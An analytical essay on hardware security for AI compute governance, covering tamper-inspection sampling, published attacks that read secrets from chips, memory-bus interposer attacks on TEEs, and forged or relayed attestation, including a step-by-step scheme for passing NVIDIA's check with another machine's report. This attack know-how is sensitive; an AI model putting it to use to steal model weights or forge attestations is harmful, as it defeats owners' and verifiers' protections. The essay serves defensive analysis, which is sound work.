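Aarne and Petrie do not expect early enclosures to withstand an owner with unrestricted access. They therefore propose a registry of chips, from which inspectors would pick some at random to check for tampering.

Suppose that the owner has tampered with a share f of the devices, and that an inspector who examines a tampered device notices with probability d. A device picked at random then reveals tampering with probability f × d. If the inspectors examine n devices, the chance that they catch at least one is about

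1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

With 1 per cent of the devices tampered with, a 50 per cent chance of noticing and a sample of 500, this gives

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)⁵⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, inspectors could achieve this by checking one device in 200, even though they miss half the tampering on the devices they check.

Aarne and Petrie give a similar example for factories. If inspectors thoroughly test one finished device in 1,000, and an attacker has compromised 1,000 of them, there is a 63 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device. (They mislabel this in a footnote as the chance that it includes none.) The chance of detecting a compromised device is also 63 per cent if the tests always find the flaw, but falls to 39 per cent if they find it half the time.

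The owner must not be able to keep tampered devices out of the sample. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating owner to tamper with only as many devices as it could plausibly report lost. Their companion report proposes that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and that each device log when it was on and off. The owner would then have to explain any time a device spent without power.

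The formula also assumes that the inspectors' misses are independent of each other, which may be too generous. Suppose the owner uses one method on every device, and there is an even chance that it leaves no trace the inspectors can find. If it does leave a trace, they always notice. Averaged over both cases, d is still 50 per cent, but the chance of a catch is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) ≈ 50 per cent.

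A larger sample would hardly improve this. An attacker who has practised on replicas has probably found such a method if one exists, so inspectors would do better to use several kinds of examination than to repeat one more often.

### When one device is enough

Sampling works well against attacks that need many devices. The table shows the chance of catching at least one tampered device among 100,000 if inspectors examine 500 at a time and detect tampering in half the tampered devices they examine. The last column assumes that they draw a new sample each month and that the marks of tampering last.

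| Devices tampered with | One inspection | Twelve inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 10 | 2.5 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 100 | 22 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 1,000 | 92 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |

An attacker would need many chips to get around rules on AI development, but perhaps only one to steal a model. Aarne and Petrie add that a few would be enough for fine-tuning an existing model or for some forbidden uses of one.

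Sampling does very little against a thief who wants one set of weights. Even if inspectors examined all 100,000 accelerators, they would have only an even chance of noticing the one that had been tampered with. By then the thief would already have a copy and would keep it. The thief may also be a foreign agent who has left the country, in which case most of the harm from discovery would fall on the victim.

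Inspectors who find an opened chip can have its stolen key revoked. Until the key is revoked, whoever holds it may be able to forge attestations.

Constantly watching every device, rather than inspecting a random selection, would improve the chance of noticing a single theft. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access and verifiable control over who enters. But the cameras protect the weights only if somebody is watching and can reach the thief before the copying is finished.

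Tamper evidence therefore seems a reasonable standard for records of how an owner used thousands of chips, but to protect valuable weights, the designer still needs something that stops the attacker or erases the keys in time.

### Telling a fault from an attack

The calculation so far covers only tampering that inspectors miss. Inspectors will also sometimes suspect an untouched device, because seals get scratched and sensors fail. Suppose they wrongly flag 1 per cent of untouched devices. In a sample of 500 from an honest owner, they would flag five on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 99 per cent.

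If an owner had tampered with 1 per cent of the devices, the inspectors would get about seven or eight alarms, five of them false. Honest owners' devices would often set off that many by chance, so the count alone would be weak evidence of tampering. To keep the risk of any false alarm in a round of 500 below 5 per cent, the inspectors could wrongly flag only about one untouched device in 10,000.

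They could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but then they would miss more real tampering. If this reduced d from 50 to 10 per cent, the chance of a catch in the earlier example would fall from 92 to 39 per cent.

Aumann and Lindell's definition allows a protocol to accuse an honest party only with negligible probability, since otherwise a real cheat could blame an anomaly in the protocol. A cheat could also claim that its computer crashed. Aumann and Lindell answer that an honest party can save its work to disk before each message and resume after a restart, so it would be very suspicious if the crash also destroyed the disk at the critical moment.

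Tampering is easier to explain away when the device is an accelerator, because accelerators often fail on their own. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. When an accelerator's "all OK" signal is missing, the most likely explanation is therefore an ordinary fault, and an attacker could make tampering look like one. The repair also gives someone a legitimate reason to open the machine.

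Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If a covert adversary can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, the threat of detection is a much weaker deterrent. But if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs.

Cankaya would first test the system to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, which must end by establishing whether an alarm came from error or malice. Cankaya has not worked out what those investigations would be, and asks readers what procedure could apply the lessons of nuclear, chemical and biological verification to AI chips.

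To find out whether somebody has probed a chip, inspectors may need to take the most intrusive step and examine it in a laboratory, unpowered and outside its enclosure. Under the exposure assumption, the owner would then have to treat everything on the chip as readable by the inspectors. An honest owner would want to erase the chip's secrets first, but allowing that would also let a dishonest owner destroy evidence. Some secrets, such as a root key in fuses, may be impossible to erase without damaging the part that the inspectors want to examine.

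## How hard it is to read secrets out of a modern chip

The many published attacks on chips support the exposure assumption to different degrees, depending on whether the chip was without power, held outside its normal voltage range, or running during the attack.

Most of the instruments used to read secrets out of a chip come from failure analysis, the work of finding out why a chip is faulty. Both tasks require seeing individual transistors and measuring the signals on them. Chip makers therefore have a reason to pay for better instruments with every generation of chips, and some laboratories rent theirs out by the hour.

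Engineers name each manufacturing generation after a length in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process with more tightly packed transistors, though the number no longer matches the size of any particular part. The H100 is made on a 5 nm-class process.

### Chips without power

Flash memory and the older EEPROM store each bit as electric charge trapped in a transistor, which holds it for years without power. In *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy* (2016), Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods read such a memory from the back of the chip. The 0s and 1s differed in brightness under the microscope, and standard image processing could turn the images into data. They called the method fast and low-cost, but the memory was built with 350 nm technology, which dates from the 1990s. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) describes a similar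 attempt on a 250 nm chip, with an industrial collaborator helping to improve the images.

Skorobogatov explains in *Data Remanence in Flash Memory Devices* that flash memory retains some charge after each erasure, so a device that zeroizes a key in flash may leave a trace of it. This is one reason to keep such keys in battery-backed memory, as IBM did.

An accelerator's root key is in fuses, and engineers use that word for several different structures. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, compare how hard they are to read:

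| Type | How it stores a bit | What an attacker needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser fuse | A laser cuts a metal link on the top layer | An optical microscope |
| Metal fuse | A current melts a thin wire | Usually an electron microscope, after removing any layers above |
| Silicide fuse | A current displaces the metal-rich coating on a strip of silicon | An electron microscope, after removing the layers above |
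| Modern antifuse | A high voltage breaks through an insulator about 1 nm thick | A transmission electron microscope, which examines very thin slices |

Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts out insulating and conducts after programming. The damage from programming is so small that manufacturers long advertised antifuses as practically unreadable. A presentation at the 2009 Flash Memory Summit repeated the claim, citing a white paper by the company Kilopass. Zonenberg and colleagues know of a security-testing firm that assumed attackers could read flash, ROM and ordinary fuses but treated antifuses as safe.

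That exception turned out to be a mistake. Zonenberg and colleagues tested the RP2350, a cheap 40 nm microcontroller whose maker, Raspberry Pi, had invited the public to attack it. They used a focused ion beam, an instrument that scans a sample with charged atoms. The beam's charge drains away through a programmed antifuse but builds up at a blank one, so the two differ in brightness even though the damage that programs an antifuse is invisible. The attack requires physical possession of the chip and destroys it.

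Their white paper, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks of preparation on practice chips, then one to two days to get a key from each target. An ion-beam instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or two to three times as much with an operator. In slides for a talk on the work, Zonenberg and colleagues put the cost of the necessary machine time at a few thousand dollars.

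Imaging the damage directly would have cost far more. A commercial laboratory quoted them slightly over $3,000 to prepare and examine one specimen. At one specimen per bit, a 256-bit key would cost

256 × $3,000 ≈ $770,000.

Zonenberg and colleagues put the cost only at more than half a million dollars, because neighbouring bits can sometimes share a specimen. An intelligence service could still afford this, as could a company that wanted a model worth much more.

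The cheaper method did not recover everything, because the RP2350's antifuses share contacts in pairs and a bright contact means only that at least one of the two bits is 1. If the neighbouring bits are blank, the attacker gets the whole key. Zonenberg and colleagues think this is often the case, because the RP2350 sets access permissions for a whole page of memory at a time and many designers will put only one key on a page.

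Two random keys side by side would protect each other better. On average, a quarter of the contacts would be dark, which shows that both bits are 0. At each bright contact, a given key's bit would be 1 with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. For a 128-bit key, the total is

128 × 3/4 × 0.918 ≈ 88 bits,

far too many to guess. The white paper's suggestion that an attacker could guess the rest when the neighbouring bits are not blank therefore seems too optimistic in this case. Storing the opposite of each bit beside it is better still, because every contact then looks bright. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend this as a stopgap, but they expect somebody to find a way of reading the two bits separately. Their own first attempt failed.

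IOActive (2025), the security company whose researchers did the work, considers other products with the same family of 40 nm memory "highly likely" to be vulnerable. The slides conclude that "any secret in on chip memory can and will be extracted", which is a stronger claim than a test of one memory design can support. The paper more cautiously advises against assuming that any semiconductor memory is unreadable, which is close to the exposure assumption.

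How hard it is to read an accelerator's root key depends largely on which kind of fuse holds it and whether the manufacturer encrypted the fuse's contents. Zonenberg and colleagues favour encrypting them with a circuit hidden among the chip's ordinary logic, because logic lacks the regular pattern that makes memory easy to find. An attacker would have to search millions of gates for the circuit, but would have to do so only once if every chip of the same model contained the same hidden key.

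### Chips held outside their normal range

Working copies of keys in registers and SRAM can outlast a loss of power if the memory is cold, or if it held the same values for so long that its transistors aged unevenly. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Khalaj Monfared et al., 2026) notes that to recover these leftover values, an attacker generally has to run a program on the chip after the wipe. Customers can run programs on a rented GPU, but not on the security processor that handles its root key.

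Chypnosis, their own attack, avoids this requirement by never letting the secret disappear. It works because memory cells keep their contents at a lower voltage than the surrounding logic needs to switch. Between those voltages, the clock and logic stop, but the registers still hold their data. Mitard and colleagues compare this to hibernation, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips* explains the name as a blend of "chip" and "hypnosis".

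The tests covered three 28 nm FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. Two were from AMD's 7 Series and one was from Microchip's PolarFire range. All three had voltage alarms, and the Microchip device could also erase itself in response to an alarm.

The alarms went off when the voltage fell over tens or hundreds of milliseconds. When it fell within microseconds, AMD's alarm missed the drop at every clock speed tested, and Microchip's alarms missed some drops, more often when the chip's clock was slow. Mitard and colleagues then added clock alarms from earlier research to one of the AMD chips. These alarms detected that the clock had stopped, but the circuit that should have overwritten the secret no longer worked.

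Chypnosis breaks the timing condition for an enclosure by preventing the erasure from running, so the attacker doesn't have to act faster than the erasure. IBM's policy of keeping the 4758's keys when the supply voltage fell was safer than it would be on a bare accelerator, because a battery powered the card's sensors and erasing circuit, and the attacker still had to get through the enclosure.

Reading the frozen data took more work. Mitard and colleagues used a laser microscope to distinguish a 0 from a 1 in a register on one AMD chip. On the other, they measured how the chip's power wiring reflected radio signals, and recovered the first byte of an encryption key. The chip held that byte in masked form, split into three random-looking shares:

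key byte = share 1 ⊕ share 2 ⊕ share 3.

Someone who learns only two of the three shares knows nothing about the key, so the researchers had to recover every bit of all three. They first took 20,000 practice measurements with known answers. Recovering the complete key would require repeating the work for the remaining bytes.

The attacker also has to control the chip's power supply and know or work out roughly how its circuits operate. Controlling the power supply meant removing parts from Microchip's board. The radio instruments are standard laboratory equipment, and a suitable microscope rents for a few hundred dollars an hour.

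Mitard and colleagues fixed the problem on both makes of chip by using registers that can clear themselves without a clock signal, which still worked at the low voltage. In a small encryption circuit on an AMD chip, the protection raised power use from 116 to 143 milliwatts and more than doubled the number of registers. That overhead would probably be acceptable for the few registers that hold a key, but not for a whole accelerator.

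It is uncertain whether Chypnosis would work on a GPU. The alarms it defeated in AMD's and Microchip's products were fixed circuits, like those in any other chip, which suggests that the problem is not limited to FPGAs. But Mitard and colleagues point out that FPGAs have larger capacitances than chips with fixed functions, which may make FPGAs more vulnerable. A data-centre GPU also has many capacitors to steady its supply voltage, some inside the package, so an attacker would have trouble lowering it quickly.

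### Running chips

Silicon is transparent to infrared light. Large modern chips usually sit face down in their packages, so the wiring is underneath and the back of the silicon faces the cooler. Someone who removes the cooler and opens the package can shine an infrared laser through the back of the chip and measure the reflection, which changes slightly with the voltage on each transistor.

AMD's September 2026 security notice, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, confirms that this works on an Artix-7, another 28 nm FPGA. Antonio Saavedra, an outside researcher, watched the chip load an encrypted configuration and recovered the data after the chip had decrypted it, so Saavedra did not need the key. The attack required unrestricted access to the back of the silicon and specialised failure-analysis equipment, and AMD gives no cost for it. AMD considers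 such access outside the product's threat model and advises customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

Lasers can also change what a chip does. Skorobogatov (2020), in *Compromising devices security via NVM controller vulnerability*, used one to disable the memory protection on an Infineon authentication chip of the 90 to 130 nm generation. This gave access to all 672 bytes of its permanent memory, although some of the contents were still encrypted. The work damaged a few dozen chips, which would be a serious problem for someone who needed the key from a particular chip, though not for someone who could copy any one of a million identical products.

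A newer attack of this kind got past stronger defences on the RP2350 A4, a later version of the chip that Raspberry Pi hardened after the public challenge. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) used laser pulses to re-enable a debugging port that the owner had permanently disabled, then recovered a 128-bit test secret. The chip's detectors for electrical disturbances were at their highest sensitivity throughout. The set-up cost about $250,000. Preparing the chip was destructive, but the chip kept running. Plin used one chip and had studied it closely before the attack.

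An attacker who measures power use or radio emissions does not always have to open the package. A circuit draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the data it handles. One measurement is mostly noise, but averaging N measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √N. If the useful signal is a hundredth as strong as the noise, the attacker therefore needs about

N = 100² = 10,000 measurements

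to bring the noise down to the same level. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) cites attacks of this general type from 2013 on the encryption system of the Stratix II, a 90 nm FPGA.

A key that the chip rarely uses is harder to measure this way. The H100 uses its root key at start-up, so an attacker might have to restart it for each measurement. If a restart took one minute, 10,000 measurements would take about a week. This is slow but possible for an owner with a spare GPU, unless the chip has masking or other countermeasures. Attacks on signing operations could be faster, because the owner can request attestations repeatedly.

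All these chips were powered and within or close to their normal voltage range, but none had any way to detect an open package or a nearby probe. The attacks therefore fit the exposure assumption only if the designer counts the package as part of the envelope.

### Do small features protect an accelerator?

The published attacks tend to use older or simpler chips than an H100:

| Work | Device and generation | State | What it recovered | Stated cost |
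|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courbon and colleagues | Flash memory, 350 nm | Off | Memory contents | Called low, without a figure |
| Skorobogatov | Infineon authentication chip, 90–130 nm | Running | All 672 bytes of permanent memory, partly encrypted | None given |
| Zonenberg and colleagues | RP2350, 40 nm | Off | Test data, with bits combined in pairs | A few thousand dollars of machine time |
| Plin | RP2350 A4, 40 nm | Running | A 128-bit test secret | $250,000 for the set-up |
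| Mitard and colleagues | AMD FPGAs, 28 nm | Frozen at low voltage | A register's state and one key byte | A few hundred dollars an hour for the microscope |
| AMD, reporting Saavedra's work | Artix-7, 28 nm | Running | Decrypted configuration data | None given |

None of these attacks read a root key from a current AI accelerator, so anyone who applies the results to an H100 is extrapolating across several generations. Someone else could have succeeded, and an intelligence service that did would probably keep quiet about it.

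People who doubt the extrapolation point to the size of the parts. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the limit of most common circuit-editing tools, such as gallium ion beams, at roughly the 7 nm generation. Lasers have a similar problem. Skorobogatov gives a resolution of about a micrometre for the infrared laser in the Infineon attack. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on roughly 814 square millimetres of silicon, so the average number in one square micrometre is

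(80 × 10⁹) / (814 × 10⁶) ≈ 98.

A laser spot of that size would cover around a hundred transistors. Modern transistors are also three-dimensional, with current flowing through thin fins that stand up from the surface. An accelerator's package combines several pieces of silicon, including the stacked memory. All this makes it easier to damage the chip while opening it and harder to find the right place to look.

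Others argue that the instruments used to attack chips are improving too. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes an ion-beam instrument that can edit circuits with a precision of 5 nm. The closest wires on a 5 nm-class chip are roughly 30 nm apart, so a beam that fine could in principle reach one wire without cutting its neighbour. *Defense-in-Depth* adds that narrower cuts let an attacker pass between the wires of a protective shield.

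An attacker can also avoid the many layers of wiring on the front of a chip by going in through the back. *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* (2020) cites work from as early as 2013 on breaking in through the silicon. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) cites optical and probing techniques that failure-analysis engineers were publishing by 2015 for "the 10 nm technology node and beyond". Manufacturers need such techniques to find and repair faults in their newest chips. The 2021 paper also cites a method that uses visible light, which gives a sharper image than infrared because its wavelength is shorter, but requires much thinner silicon.

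Stacking can also create new openings. AMD (2025) warned that someone who takes apart certain multi-part FPGAs can reach the connections between the pieces of silicon and read the configuration, which was unencrypted there because AMD had treated those connections as internal. The warning covered the UltraScale+ series, a 16 nm generation with fin-shaped transistors. An accelerator's GPU and HBM have comparable connections inside the package, and these carry the weights unencrypted if the HBM holds plaintext. An attacker would still have to keep the system working with its package open, which would be much harder than reading an FPGA's configuration.

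The argument about small features is more convincing for circuit editing than for reading fuses. Editing a circuit means cutting or joining particular wires without ruining the rest, and Petrie's off-switch would force an attacker to do this thousands of times per chip. Reading a fuse only requires telling one state from another, and the fuse can be far larger than a transistor in the logic. Zonenberg and colleagues measured a memory cell in the RP2350 at about 571 by 438 nm, so each side is more than ten times the 40 nm in the name of the chip's process generation. *Hardware Security Evaluation of MAX 10 FPGA* (2019) found that the flash cells in the MAX 10, a 55 nm FPGA, are large enough to see with an optical microscope, whereas reverse engineering the surrounding logic would take a lot of time and money.

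Antifuses may not shrink as fast as logic, because programming them takes a voltage several times higher than the logic uses, and the cell needs an insulator thick enough to survive it. An accelerator's generation is therefore weaker evidence of how safe its root key is than of how hard its circuits are to modify. The size of the H100's fuses and the protections around them would be better evidence of the key's safety than its 5 nm-class process.

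Practice is also more expensive. A beginner can ruin dozens of RP2350s for the price of a meal, whereas accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each when new. Broken or retired ones would be cheaper and would serve for most of the preparation. After that, the attacker's chances depend on whether any key will do. Suppose each attempt destroys the secret 30 per cent of the time. Someone who wants a key from any genuine H100 can buy two and succeed with probability

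1 − 0.3² = 91 per cent.

Someone who wants the key from one particular H100 has a single attempt and a 70 per cent chance.

The evidence seems to justify treating a root key in unprotected fuses as readable by a state, and perhaps by a well-funded company. It is much weaker for weights in the HBM of a running accelerator, where an attacker has to reach data that fades without power, inside a package that breaks easily. A designer may still choose to assume those weights are exposed, but the published attacks do not show that anyone can read them today.

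### AMD's protection for the back of the chip

On 12 November 2026, AMD announced a partial defence against attacks through the back of a chip. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reproduces the company's press release, the new Versal TR chips have a second piece of silicon bonded over the whole back of the main one. This cover contains sensors that detect physical attacks, and the chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with it. A laser would have to pass through the cover to reach the circuits.

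The chips also have an extra detector for voltage disturbances, including simultaneous ones on two supply lines, and a sensor for ageing in memory cells. These seem relevant to the attacks on frozen and worn memory, although AMD does not mention Chypnosis. The detectors would help against Chypnosis only if the chip could still respond to them after its clock had stopped.

The cover is a small secure enclosure built into the package. It should make live probing much harder, but it may do less to protect a chip without power. Even if the chip will not start, someone could still dismantle it and read its permanent memory. Zonenberg and colleagues did not need the RP2350 to run, and they reached its antifuses from the front. The cover would protect stored keys from this attack only if the chip needed something from an intact cover to decrypt them, as with an enclosure PUF. AMD did not say in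 its announcement whether the chip works this way.

*AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended customers as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. The chips perform at most 369 trillion simple operations per second, less than a fifth of an H100's capacity, so they cannot replace the accelerators that train large models. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028.

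Putting the same cover on a large accelerator would be difficult because heat leaves through the back of the silicon. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, and its cooler has to sit as close to the silicon as possible. A second layer with sensors between them would impede cooling, and the sensors would have to distinguish an attack from the chip's own rapid temperature changes.

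## How much damage one extracted attestation key does

Suppose an attacker can read the secrets out of an accelerator for $50,000, and a company owns 100,000 accelerators. Both figures are only illustrative. If every chip holds the same secret, the attacker opens one chip and has the secret of the whole fleet for $50,000, or 50 cents per accelerator. If every chip holds a different secret, the attacker has to open them all, at a cost of

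100,000 × $50,000 = $5 billion,

which is roughly what the accelerators themselves might cost.

Unique secrets therefore protect stored data very well, because a key from one chip decrypts only the data on that chip. They protect attestation much less, because a remote verifier usually accepts a signature from any genuine chip. An attacker who extracts one key can copy it to as many ordinary computers as they like. If they set up 10,000 fake machines, the extraction costs $5 per machine.

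| Secret read from one chip | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Storage key shared by the fleet | The data on every chip |
| Storage key unique to the chip | The data on that chip |
| Attestation key, if the verifier accepts any genuine chip | Any number of fake machines |
| Attestation key, if the verifier accepts only known chips and allows each one connection at a time | One fake machine, in place of the real one |

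A thief with a storage key can read data the owner has already stored, whereas a stolen attestation key mainly endangers data the owner has not sent yet. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the TEE makes a new key pair each time it asks for the data key, so a thief cannot use the attestation key to decrypt recordings of earlier requests. But the thief can make a new request from a fake machine, receive the data key and decrypt the weights without probing an accelerator's memory.

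Some systems still rely on shared secrets. *Breaking Trusted Execution Environments via Memory Bus Interposition* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Secret, a blockchain network meant to keep its users' contracts confidential. All the computers that validate Secret's transactions hold the same master key inside Intel's SGX. The researchers extracted a private key from one computer and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network.

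### Four attacks on the memory bus

Since 2025, researchers have published four attacks that use an interposer on a server's main memory. All four target the processor's TEE, not the accelerator's. They matter for AI chips because customers usually check a rented accelerator through software running in the processor's TEE.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, an attack that uses a passive interposer on DDR4, the older of the two generations of server memory now in common use. According to Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer*, they recovered an SGX attestation key in about 45 minutes with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could then sign false statements that a program was running inside a genuine Intel enclave. Intel replied that such attacks were outside SGX's threat model.

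Battering RAM, which also works on DDR4, changes what the processor reads. It uses an interposer that costs $50, according to The Hacker News (2025). The interposer behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes two attacks that use this redirection. On Intel machines, the researchers copied a victim's encrypted data into their own enclave, where the processor decrypted it for them. On AMD machines, they recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while starting a malicious one, so AMD's security processor signed a report that the malicious machine was genuine.

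The Battering RAM attacker needs access to the motherboard and privileged control of the server's software. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, suggests that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could get that access, and that the attack would leave no trace (KU Leuven, 2025). AMD declines to release any mitigation in its bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* because the attack falls outside its threat model.

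Keysight wrote on 22 October 2025 that the two attacks did not directly apply to newer DDR5 memory or to TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines. Six days later the WireTap team published TEE.fail, which works on both.

Chuang and colleagues built their DDR5 interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier research had put the price of a memory-bus attack at about $170,000, which had given people who ran TEEs some comfort. The interposer could monitor only one of the server's sixteen or more memory channels, so they modified the operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. An attacker therefore needs control of the operating system as well as a few minutes with the hardware. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as a three-minute attack.

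SGX and TDX both depend on one small Intel program that holds the machine's certification key, which it uses to approve attestation keys. When this program signs something, it looks up table entries that depend on a secret number. Because the memory encryption is deterministic, the researchers could match each encrypted lookup to an entry and work out the secret number after observing only one signature. Intel's service rated the machine they attacked as fully up to date.

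With the certification key, the researchers could approve their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report, on any computer. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. This is serious for the program's owner but does not let the attacker forge AMD's attestations. The difference comes from where each company keeps its keys. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's attestation key is in main memory, where an interposer can reach it.

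Neither company offered a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation, and Intel kept its exclusion of physical attacks. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the encryption in existing processors.

TEE.fail also weakens the $5 billion calculation. That figure assumes that every extraction costs as much as the last, which may be roughly true when a laboratory has to grind away each chip. An interposer is reusable. If 100,000 accelerators sit eight to a server, there are 12,500 servers, and an owner who spent an hour on each could extract a key from all of them in

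12,500 hours ≈ 6 years of work for one person.

A team of twelve could finish in six months. Unique keys give much less protection against an attack that takes so little labor, although an outsider would still have to open thousands of servers unnoticed.

DDRop, published in September 2026, is the first attack to alter data on a DDR5 memory bus. Its interposer board blocks chosen writes, leaving the old contents in memory. Server memory encryption does not check that data is current, so the processor later accepts those contents as up to date. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) lists $159 of parts per device when building ten, excluding research and assembly. TEE.fail needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus, which someone might notice. The DDRop board is small, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker also has to control the server's hypervisor and start-up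 firmware, but can do everything else remotely.

On Intel machines, the researchers used dropped writes to access memory that TDX should have protected. With that access, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and restored the original settings, so its attestation still looked normal. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They also started their own virtual machine and used the same access to replace its launch measurement, the record of its initial software, with that of a trusted one. Intel's genuine key then signed the false measurement.

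TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks stops the DDRop attack on another customer's virtual machine, but the attacker can still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP. The researchers told both companies before publishing. DDRop is a physical attack on the memory bus, so it falls under the exclusions that Intel and AMD had already announced.

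These attacks all undermine attestation, but a verifier has to respond to them differently depending on whether the attacker leaves with a key:

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the attacker takes away | Where the attacker can forge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Anywhere |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | $50 | Victims' data | On the AMD server with the interposer |
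| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The key that certifies Intel attestation keys | Anywhere |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Under $200 | Victims' data | On the Intel server with the interposer |

An attacker who uses DDRop has to run each fake virtual machine on a server with an interposer, which an inspector could find. After using WireTap or TEE.fail, the attacker can remove the interposer, so an inspector would find nothing.

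An attacker may not need any hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD processors that lets a malicious hypervisor read protected memory and forge valid attestation reports. The attack misdirects the security processor's reads and writes while the server starts. As with DDRop, the genuine key stays in the machine and signs a false statement. A designer who thinks only about readout would miss that preventing key extraction is of little use if an attacker can choose what the key signs.

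### Passing NVIDIA's check with another computer's report

Chuang and colleagues did not need to attack an NVIDIA chip to defeat NVIDIA's attestation. The processor and the GPU sign separate reports, and the GPU's report did not tie the GPU to a particular processor. The customer relied on the software in the confidential virtual machine to make sure that the GPU was attached to the same computer. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they could replace that software with anything. The deception goes like this:

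1. The attacker extracts the certification key from one Intel server.
2. The attacker runs the customer's workload on a different machine, with no TEE, and signs a report that it is running approved software in a confidential virtual machine.
3. A genuine NVIDIA GPU in another computer produces a valid report about itself.
4. The attacker sends both reports to the customer.
5. The customer checks the processor's report against Intel's certificates and the GPU's report against NVIDIA's. Both pass.

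Asking for a fresh report does not solve the problem. Verifiers usually send a random number that the device must include in its report, so that nobody can reuse an old report. But here the attacker could forward the number to the other computer and receive a new report that contains it.

The researchers tried this on dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running applications in TDX virtual machines. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while running without any TEE protection. The strength of the accelerator's own key may therefore hardly matter for protecting a model's weights. If the key service accepts this pair of reports, an attacker can obtain the weights with a $1,000 attack on an Intel server, however much it would cost to read the fuses of an H100.

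### Attested connections that end at the wrong machine

A customer who has verified a machine still needs to be sure they are talking to that machine. Many services use attested TLS for this. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and the attested version adds a TEE's report to the handshake, the key exchange at the start of a connection.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two protocols that replace the usual certificate, which names the server's owner, with evidence about the server's software. It found that an attacker could divert a connection to a different server, because the customer learns that some genuine machine is running the right program but not whose machine it is. An attacker who controls the network needs the attestation key of only one machine, anywhere in the world, to redirect traffic meant for a particular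 provider, according to *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet standards body. A later version of the draft explains that the attack is possible when the attestation report does not include a unique hardware identifier.

In January 2026, Sardar and two other researchers reported a related problem called a relay attack. The attacker connects to the genuine server, takes the evidence meant for that connection, and uses it in a separate connection with the customer. The customer has verified a real TEE but is sending data to the attacker, who can read it and pass it on so that the service still seems to work. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay. The affected products include Meta's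 Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* confirms that its own product is affected and says the finding covers all current protocols that exchange the evidence during the handshake.

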